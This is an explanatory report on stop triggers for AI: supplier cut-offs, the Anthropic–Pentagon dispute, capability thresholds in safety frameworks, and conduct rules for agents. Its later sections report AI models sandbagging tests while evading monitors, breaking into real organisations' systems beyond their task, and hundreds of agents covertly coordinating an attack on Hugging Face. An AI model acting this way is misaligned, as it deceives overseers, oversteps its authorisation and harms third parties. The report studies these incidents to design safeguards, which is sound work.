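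On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some services to the unit, including specific cloud storage and AI services. It continued to protect Israel against cyberattacks and to supply the ministry with other software and services. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, adds that the company gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. That seems a reasonable way to handle partial evidence. Only the customer could open the files, so it was fair to expect the customer to provide the proof. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* objects that the contents of the data were never examined, and the public still has no independent finding on what the files held.

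The stop probably did little to limit the surveillance. Berger notes that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had expected the move, backed up the data and suffered no damage to its operations. Microsoft's summary mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. A supplier can enforce "we do not provide technology for this" alone, but it would need its competitors to refuse as well to enforce "nobody may do this".

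The stop also came roughly three years after the storage reportedly began, and only because of journalists' work. Microsoft charges for storage, so it presumably had the volume figures all along. If someone had been required to compare those figures with the contract's purpose, the question might have come up much earlier. The company has since promised stronger reviews before it signs national security contracts, and periodic reviews of how its policies apply when the scope of work changes or events intervene. Employees can report concerns anonymously through a new channel. These changes address the right weaknesses, but Microsoft's summary gives no threshold at which a review must begin or a service must stop.

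### Anthropic's two limits

Microsoft enforced terms that its customer had already accepted. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fell out with its customer, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), over whether the contract could include such terms.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security users, since March 2025. The Claude Gov usage policy allowed some uses that Anthropic forbids for ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop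 every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had different reasons for each limit. It objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and mistakes could have grave consequences. A better model might remove that objection, so this limit resembles a stop with a restart condition. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. DW quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Better models would strengthen that objection, so the surveillance limit is a red line in the full sense.

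On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Anthropic on 24 February, called its concerns "understandable", and said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the government shut a company out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential.

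Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic went to court twice on 9 March because the government had relied on two statutes. In California it won on nearly every claim. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had misused the statute. Importantly, Anthropic could not access its models once the department had installed them, so it could not sabotage them there.

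The ruling does not give suppliers a right to have their limits accepted. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* quotes an earlier decision in the same case, in which the court noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using Claude and find a supplier who allowed all lawful uses. The court considered whether the company or the department should decide what is safe to be a question of public policy that it did not have to answer.

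The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized. The company's motives, however noble, did not change the outcome. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim about tampering after deployment, but the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates.

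The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had misread the statute. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a report carried by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, quotes her as saying that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Whether a restriction is disclosed matters for any supplier with a red line, because a customer can plan around a published restriction or buy elsewhere, while a hidden one could ruin an operation.

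The dispute is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

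For now the department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Nobody has a firm figure for the cost to Anthropic. The company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The April order, excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), contrasted this with Amodei's public statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected and with some evidence that the refusal had been good for business.

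Contractors that built products on Claude also carry some of the risk, although they had no part in the dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that these contractors face possible breaches of contract and disruption to their services.

### Comparing the clauses

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its post about the deal lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. The contract, however, permits "all lawful purposes" and rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On 2 March the parties added a passage on surveillance.

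Two invented cases show how much the wording matters. In the first, a military analyst buys a year of phone location records for an American city from a data broker. She asks the model which phones visited both a naval base and a foreign consulate. She is looking for spies, but most of the phones belong to Americans who have done nothing wrong. In the second, a drone loses contact with its operator, picks out a vehicle with people in it, and attacks. The table gives a plain reading of each wording, but a court might read some of them differently.

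| Wording | The location records | The drone | Who settles a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban, as Anthropic wanted | Probably forbidden, because the search covers a whole city | Forbidden | Both sides, arguing about what "mass" means |
| "All lawful uses", as the department wanted | Allowed unless a law forbids the purchase or the search | Allowed unless a law forbids it | The department's lawyers, at least at first |
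| Human control "where required", in OpenAI's contract | Unaffected, unless the next decision legally needs a human's approval | Allowed unless a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control | Largely the department, which writes the policy |
| OpenAI's surveillance passage of 2 March | Forbidden if the aim is to track Americans, unclear if the aim is to find foreign agents | Unaffected | Whoever can show what the analyst intended |

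OpenAI's original contract also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The analyst could argue that her search has a narrow purpose and that anyone can buy the data.

The March passage deals with that second reply by naming "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It is stricter than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because deliberately tracking a single American is enough to breach the passage. However, it covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, and intent is a poor indicator. An engineer could check a clause that forbade the model to process location records from inside the United States without a court order, because the coordinates are in the data. But that clause would also block some harmless work, such as planning an evacuation before a hurricane.

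The weapons clause depends on rules that the department can partly rewrite. OpenAI says later changes to those rules would not loosen the clause, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) disputes this, based on the published wording, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and the standard treatise on American contract law. If the paper is right, the department could widen its own permission by relaxing a directive. International law is unlikely to fill the gap soon, because states have postponed a decision on autonomous weapons until 2028.

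OpenAI relies less on the clause than on how it supplies the model. The department reaches the model only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in the cloud, so the invented attack could not happen with OpenAI's model on that drone, whatever the contract allowed. But a cloud model could still choose targets for drones that remain connected, and preventing that would depend on the clause's wording and the engineers.

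Anthropic's limits were worded more firmly, but the company had almost no way to check compliance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it could not enforce the limits technically or directly see how the department used Claude. A monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. It would probably have learned of a breach as Microsoft did, from a journalist or an insider.

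For its limits to be effective, a supplier needs firm wording and a way to check compliance. The Washington ruling makes that combination legally awkward, because the majority treated Anthropic's ability to shape the model's behaviour as part of the risk. The department accepted OpenAI keeping more technical control than Anthropic had, which suggests that it objected mainly to a supplier deciding which lawful uses were acceptable.

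### Who should decide

There is a strong democratic argument for the government's position. Voters can remove a president, and courts can review what the armed forces do, but nobody elected Amodei. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The practical argument is that a commander cannot base a plan on a tool whose maker might reinterpret "mass surveillance" during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty when a supplier of something essential keeps control over lawful military uses.

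Suppliers can answer that they know best where their product fails, that the law lags behind the technology, and that a government's right to decide what is lawful does not oblige anyone to sell to it. Berger adds that security agencies under pressure are bad at restraining themselves and that courts tend to defer to them in wartime, so a supplier may be the only effective outside check. He is still uneasy about this power. If Microsoft may withdraw cloud storage because it dislikes a surveillance operation, he asks, should it also worry about Word and Excel?

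The two positions are mostly compatible. A government can decide what is lawful while a supplier decides what it will sell, and in court neither side disputed the other's right to do so. The government's best argument is about reliability, and a supplier can largely meet it by stating its limits before signing and agreeing to a notice period and an orderly handover. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier. Hegseth's remark that he had many other vendors also weakens the claim that Anthropic held a veto. The supplier's case would be much weaker if only two or three companies could provide the technology and all of them refused, because they would then be setting the country's defence policy.

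Any deployer can lose a system because its supplier objects to a use, even if the deployer never negotiates with a defence ministry. Before signing, the police force with the transcription service should ask which uses would lead the supplier to cut off access, what evidence the supplier would act on, and how many days the force would have to find a replacement.

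## Which model capabilities can trigger a stop?

A capability trigger applies to what a model could do, even if no one has asked the model to do it. The police force's supplier can cut off access once it learns what the force is doing with the transcripts, but for some dangers that would be too late. If a model can find unknown flaws in a power grid's software and write the code to exploit them, one malicious customer may be enough to cause a disaster. Several developers have written capability triggers into their safety frameworks.

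### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk of harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, not achievable with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

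Next, OpenAI's testers run automated evaluations. For each one, the company has set a score in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Because an attacker would try to get around refusals, the testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses. They also give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since somebody may later find a better way to bring them out. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as an expert attack on the system or a laboratory study.

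If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards. They list the ways this deployment could lead to severe harm, match each with a safeguard, and estimate how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews both reports and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

A test score alone therefore does not trigger a stop, because the committee weighs it against all the other evidence. By contrast, one false message takes the billing assistant offline. But the billing assistant is already running, so a slow decision leaves it in use, while an unreleased model stays off the market during the delay.

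The three categories cover only part of the campaigners' list. Self-replication is one of the easier red lines to define, but OpenAI only studies it as a "research category" and has not set a threshold for it. The company removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now deals with it through its rules for models and users.

The IDAIS scientists' red line on misleading testers appears in the framework as "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in a test. OpenAI's response is to find a test method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound for what the model can do. This is becoming more difficult. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, so the result doesn't show that the model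 tends to sandbag, but its ability to do so makes a clean test result less reliable.

### What follows when a model reaches a threshold

Other developers have built similar mechanisms. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, paired capability thresholds with sets of protections called AI Safety Levels. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and relies on early warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches them. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with yellow lines for early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk.

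The table compares thresholds for biological weapons. Except for OpenAI's, the entries describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer must do | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Secure the model and add safeguards against misuse | Release waits for the safeguards |
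| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process itself with laboratory equipment | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Blocked for the time being |
| Anthropic, first weapons threshold | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Apply stricter security and filtering | Release with added safeguards |
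| Google DeepMind, first weapons threshold | Substantially help actors with limited resources to cause mass casualties | Make a written case that the release is safe | General release waits for internal approval |
| Shanghai, yellow line | Show early signs of dangerous capability | Strengthen safeguards and control the deployment | Restricted |
| Shanghai, red line | Pose an intolerable risk | Suspend development, deployment or both | Blocked |

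Under most of these thresholds, the developer must add safeguards and may then sell the model. Only OpenAI's Critical level and the Shanghai red line stop development, and OpenAI's halt ends once the company has specified its safeguards. The Shanghai design is most like the nuclear plant's, because its yellow line acts as a safety margin for the red one.

OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 is useful because a fixed baseline shows how much risk has accumulated. If testers compared each model only with the one before it, every step might look small, and the company could reach a dangerous level without ever recording a large increase. However, OpenAI has kept the right to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce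 it publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but they still allow a competitor's behaviour to change OpenAI's trigger.

### Safety margins and the EU's acceptance criteria

Developers chose these thresholds themselves, but outsiders have tried to set standards for how they should choose. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises organizations to compare a model with an appropriate base case, to tell a "minimal" increase in risk from a "substantial" one, and to leave a safety margin for errors in the estimate. It favors "good, not perfect" thresholds now over exact ones later.

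An invented example combines the two pieces of advice. In a planning exercise, 10 of 100 biology students succeed with a search engine and 25 of 100 succeed with the model's help, an increase of 15 percentage points. If the developer considers an increase of 20 points intolerable, the model passes. But a better prompt might raise the increase to 20 points next month. To leave a margin, the developer could set the threshold at 10 points, and the model would fail.

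Raman and colleagues also think the companies' frameworks are too narrow. They count large-scale discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption among the intolerable risks, and they call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. That criticism is fair, because a less capable model that screens millions of job applicants may do more damage than a more capable one that nobody can misuse. Still, a developer can measure a capability before release, while the damage from the screening depends on the employers who buy the system.

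The European Union has turned part of this into a procedure. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. The second draft, as Raman and colleagues quote it, asked for conditions under which development "will not proceed due to insufficient mitigations". The final version of July 2025 requires signatories to define acceptance criteria for each "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Normally, the developer must

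- divide each risk into measurable tiers, defined at least partly by what the model can do,
- include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached,
- explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable,
- allow a safety margin.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access, or withholding or recalling the model. The Code does not fix the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so two signatories could set very different limits and both comply. But they have to write down and justify their limits, so the regulator can question them.

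OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a California law. The requirement for a tier that has not yet been reached matters for OpenAI now, because Astra has reached Critical, the highest cyber level in the Preparedness Framework. To meet the requirement, OpenAI would need either a tier above Critical or another kind of criterion.

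### Did OpenAI follow its rule on Critical cyber capability?

The Preparedness Framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers do not know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In either case, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

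On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and said it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Other work continued. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August, while some training and evaluation met the new requirements. The company was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

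OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, the testers built a second version from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this version than the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it took control of a computer after a browser opened a file, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

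These results strongly support the claim that Astra can attack protected systems by itself. Whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI chose the more cautious answer and began releasing the model two days later.

| What the framework provides | What OpenAI did | Did it meet the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls | Paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest | No, if the duty began on 7 August; arguably yes, if it began with the designation |
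| Reduce the risk sufficiently during development | Isolated its test environments, restricted network access and monitored the model's use of tools | Yes, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| Reduce the risk sufficiently before release | Trained the model to refuse more, added monitoring and limited the advanced cyber features | Yes, in OpenAI's own judgement |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a duty) | Was still planning the update on 18 August | Apparently not |

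The answer to the first row depends on the date. The framework requires a halt when a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI did not conclude that its model had done so until 1 September, when it had new controls in place. On this reading, the duty to halt ended as soon as it began. For models that OpenAI only expects to reach Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards, which OpenAI did introduce.

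The rule would be of little use if it applied only once the danger was certain, because a model with these abilities is dangerous even while engineers are still testing it. OpenAI deserves credit for acting when it could not rule out the danger, but it took a milder step than the one in its table. It had earlier paused some training for two weeks, but it attributes that pause to the Hugging Face break-in, not to Astra's rating.

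The word "specified" is another weakness, since the company can end a halt by writing its own standard. OpenAI says its safeguards must robustly prevent criminals from using Astra to develop such attacks, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the post gives no percentage that would have been too low for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, had already criticized the safeguards for the High level because it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

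By its own account, OpenAI met a narrow reading of its rule but did not "halt further development" as most people would understand the phrase. The original rule, in OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, left less room for this. It allowed the company to continue developing a model only if the model scored "high" or below with safeguards in place, and to deploy it only at "medium" or below. To release Astra under that rule, OpenAI would have had to claim that its safeguards lowered the risk by two levels.

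The Critical rating restricted the release without blocking it, much as the Seoul commitments allow with the phrase "unless adequately mitigated". The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that the general version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates an attack. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In this report's terms, OpenAI split one model into several deployments with different access.

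### A common limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's framework only covers dangers that somebody has built a test for. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects new capabilities to emerge that nobody is testing for. On 22 November 2026 he proposed that all leading developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they understand and monitor their models better.

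Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every token that could come next. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 90%, its log-loss for that token is 0.11. At 50%, the log-loss is 0.69. The average log-loss over a whole text is the log-perplexity, and a lower figure means better predictions. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

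According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main dataset and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki saw "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics in models below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, and he expects further leaps between 0.68 and 0.70. If this pattern holds, perplexity could warn developers that new capabilities are coming even if they do not know which ones, which none of the capability tests in the frameworks can do.

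The proposal is still far from a stop trigger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also did not specify which safety milestone would let developers continue, how to measure it or who would verify it. He gave the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

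Davidmanheim (2026) raised an objection about tokens the same day in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so the same total spread over more tokens gives a lower score. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70, two equally good models could read the same 6,000-character text and only one of them reach the limit.

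| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-loss on the text | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number of tokens | 1,300 | 1,500 |
| Log-loss per token | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Position at a limit of 0.70 | May continue | Must stop |
| Log-loss per character | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The remedy, shown in the last row, is to divide by something that does not depend on how a developer splits up text. OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy, which is true of the arithmetic. Davidmanheim accepts that an adjustment is possible, but thinks a developer seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

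Agreeing on the text is harder. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which its competitors cannot use. A public text would not be much better, because developers could train on it, deliberately or by accident. A neutral body could keep a secret text and run every model on it, but developers would have to give that body access to unreleased models.

Pachocki himself lists the differences between datasets as a weakness. Another weakness on his list, as Mint's *Explained* reports it, seems more serious. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases what the model can do but does not lower its perplexity. A developer could therefore stop at 0.71, teach the model to reason better, and end up with a system that is far more dangerous but still within the limit. In a comment under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman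 asks whether the limit would leave all such later training unrestricted. He would prefer to cap the computing power developers use.

Stein-Perlman also thinks developers could easily worsen a model's perplexity without losing much useful ability. This is mathematically plausible. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because a more confident model has to be correspondingly more accurate to get a better score. Suppose two models answer questions with two options. The first is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80%, so its average log-loss is 0.50. The second is right 90% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99.9%. Its rare mistakes are penalised so heavily that its average log-loss is worse, at 0.69. The second model is more accurate, but it looks weaker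 by this measure and could go unnoticed by a regulator for longer. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, although he agrees that a limit on initial training alone would not be enough.

OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November, in a post by the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarizes two principles: how much smarter than people AI may become should have limits, which can change over time, and developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. The company now wants to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations", which would partly answer the objection about reasoning. It also wants the test for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can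 follow what a model is doing.

That choice partly specifies the proposal's restart condition. It could also lead to a long stop, since OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the new post still doesn't specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. OpenAI has started on two of the eight decisions that a checkable rule requires, the indicator and the restart condition. The company expects that applying such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

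### Capability triggers for deployers

A hospital can make its approval of a deployment depend on what the developer has found, since it cannot measure a model's perplexity or find out whether the model could attack a power grid. The approval should name the model version, the supplier's risk ratings at the time, and the tools and data the system can reach. If any of these changes, the approval lapses.

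OpenAI treats its own reports similarly. Under its Preparedness Framework, a significant change in how it deploys an existing model can require a new assessment, for example if OpenAI adds major features or lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). An update that turns out unexpectedly capable also needs one. A deployer can adapt this list.

| Event | What the deployer does at once | What it needs before it resumes or proceeds |
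|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Stays on the old version, or suspends the deployment if it can't | The original acceptance tests, repeated on the new model |
| The supplier raises a risk rating | Suspends deployments whose access makes that risk relevant | A review of access and safeguards by someone outside the team that uses the system |
| The supplier unlocks a restricted capability | Leaves it switched off | A stated need and a named person responsible |
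| The deployer adds a tool or data source | Blocks the new connection | Approval of the wider access |
| The supplier rewrites its safety framework | Keeps running | A check, within a month perhaps, that the ratings still mean the same thing |

The second row needs care because a higher rating does not make every deployment more dangerous. Suppose the hospital's billing assistant and its IT department's coding agent both run on a model that the supplier moves from High to Critical in cybersecurity. The billing assistant can only read payment records and send messages, so a quick check of its permissions may be enough. The coding agent can run commands on the hospital's network, so the IT department should suspend it until someone has removed the passwords it does not need, confined it to a test environment and confirmed that its logs work. Treating both systems alike would either interrupt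 the billing service for little reason or leave the coding agent running with too much access.

Like the bank, the hospital needs a contract clause requiring notice of changes, and it should ask for the right to stay on an old version for some time. If a supplier publishes no risk ratings, the hospital can treat the model as if it had the highest rating and limit its access accordingly. This will sometimes be stricter than necessary, but it gives suppliers a reason to publish ratings.

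The hospital also needs a plan for stops that the supplier imposes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse, including work that has nothing to do with cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops. If the coding agent is halfway through moving patient records when that happens, the IT staff must be able to restore the old database.

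Finally, a deployer can test capabilities that depend on its own systems. For example, only the hospital can find out whether its billing assistant can open medical notes. In a copy of the system with invented patients, an employee tells the assistant to try, first directly and then with tricks a dishonest caller might use. If it succeeds even once, the hospital blocks the release until an engineer has removed the access it used, even if the assistant would never have tried this unprompted.

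## Which actions by a running system can trigger a stop?

Before release, the hospital can test whether its billing assistant can open medical notes, but it cannot test everything the system will do over months of work. It therefore also needs triggers that apply while the system is running. Some concern conduct, such as an agent logging in to a server unrelated to its task. Others concern loss of control and apply when people can no longer monitor or stop the system, even if it has done nothing wrong.

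Suppose the IT department's coding agent has to move old patient records to a new database overnight. It will take thousands of small steps while almost nobody is in the building, so the staff have to decide beforehand which steps should stop the job.

### Authorized scope

Nearly every conduct trigger depends on what the agent was allowed to do. Its authorized scope is the set of systems, data, tools, accounts and people it may use or contact for one task, plus any limits on time and spending.

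The instruction "Move the old records and fix whatever gets in the way" is too vague to define an agent's scope. If a firewall blocks the transfer and the agent changes the firewall's settings, it has arguably done as it was told. A trigger that stops the agent "if it acts outside its task" doesn't resolve whether this was a breach, as the security officer will say, or initiative, as the project manager will say. A usable instruction names the two databases, one account and one folder for temporary files that the agent may use, and requires approval for anything else. A program can then compare the target of every command with that list.

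The hospital can test the wording before the agent starts by having two employees separately mark the same 50 log entries as inside or outside the scope. If they disagree on more than one or two entries, somebody should rewrite the instruction.

The trigger also should not depend on what the agent believes. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and Claude reasonably assumed that the systems it found were part of the exercise.

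The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognized that the systems were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also recognized this, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only the newest, an internal prototype, stopped on its own, after going further than Anthropic would have liked. In each case, separate software with a list of permitted addresses could have flagged the first outside connection, whether or not the model believed the target was real.

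### Conduct that should stop an agent

The red lines of the IDAIS scientists and the World Economic Forum council cover self-replication, breaking into computers, gaining power and misleading overseers. Neither list has an entry for agents that secretly work together, but the events of 2026 are a good reason to add one. The table turns these concerns into triggers for the coding agent.

| Conduct | What stops the hospital's coding agent | What could set off the trigger innocently |
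|---|---|---|
| Access outside the task | It logs in, or tries to log in, to a system that is not on its list | Someone has moved a database to a new address |
| Unapproved copying or acquisition of resources | It copies its own software, creates an account, starts another machine or uses a password that nobody issued to it | Backup software copies the folder in which the agent works |
| Deception of operators | It alters a log, or reports a step as finished when the database's own records show otherwise | The network dropped a command that seemed to have worked |
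| Covert coordination | It exchanges messages with another agent outside the approved channel | Two agents happen to read the same temporary file |

Failed attempts should count too. An agent that tries a locked door has already left its task, and the next door may be open.

Deception is the hardest of these to define because the word implies intent, which a log does not record. The hospital can use only false reports about important steps as the trigger and leave intent for the later review. If the agent reports checking 10,000 records it never opened, its supervisor can no longer rely on its reports, whether it lied or made a mistake.

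Coordination needs a careful definition because many companies want their agents to work together. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to delegate tasks to one another through an official tool. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that unauthorized communication often began when one agent left a note, usually as a reminder to itself, and another agent found it. The hospital can tolerate such a note, but it should stop both agents once the second one answers.

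### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of its servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories.

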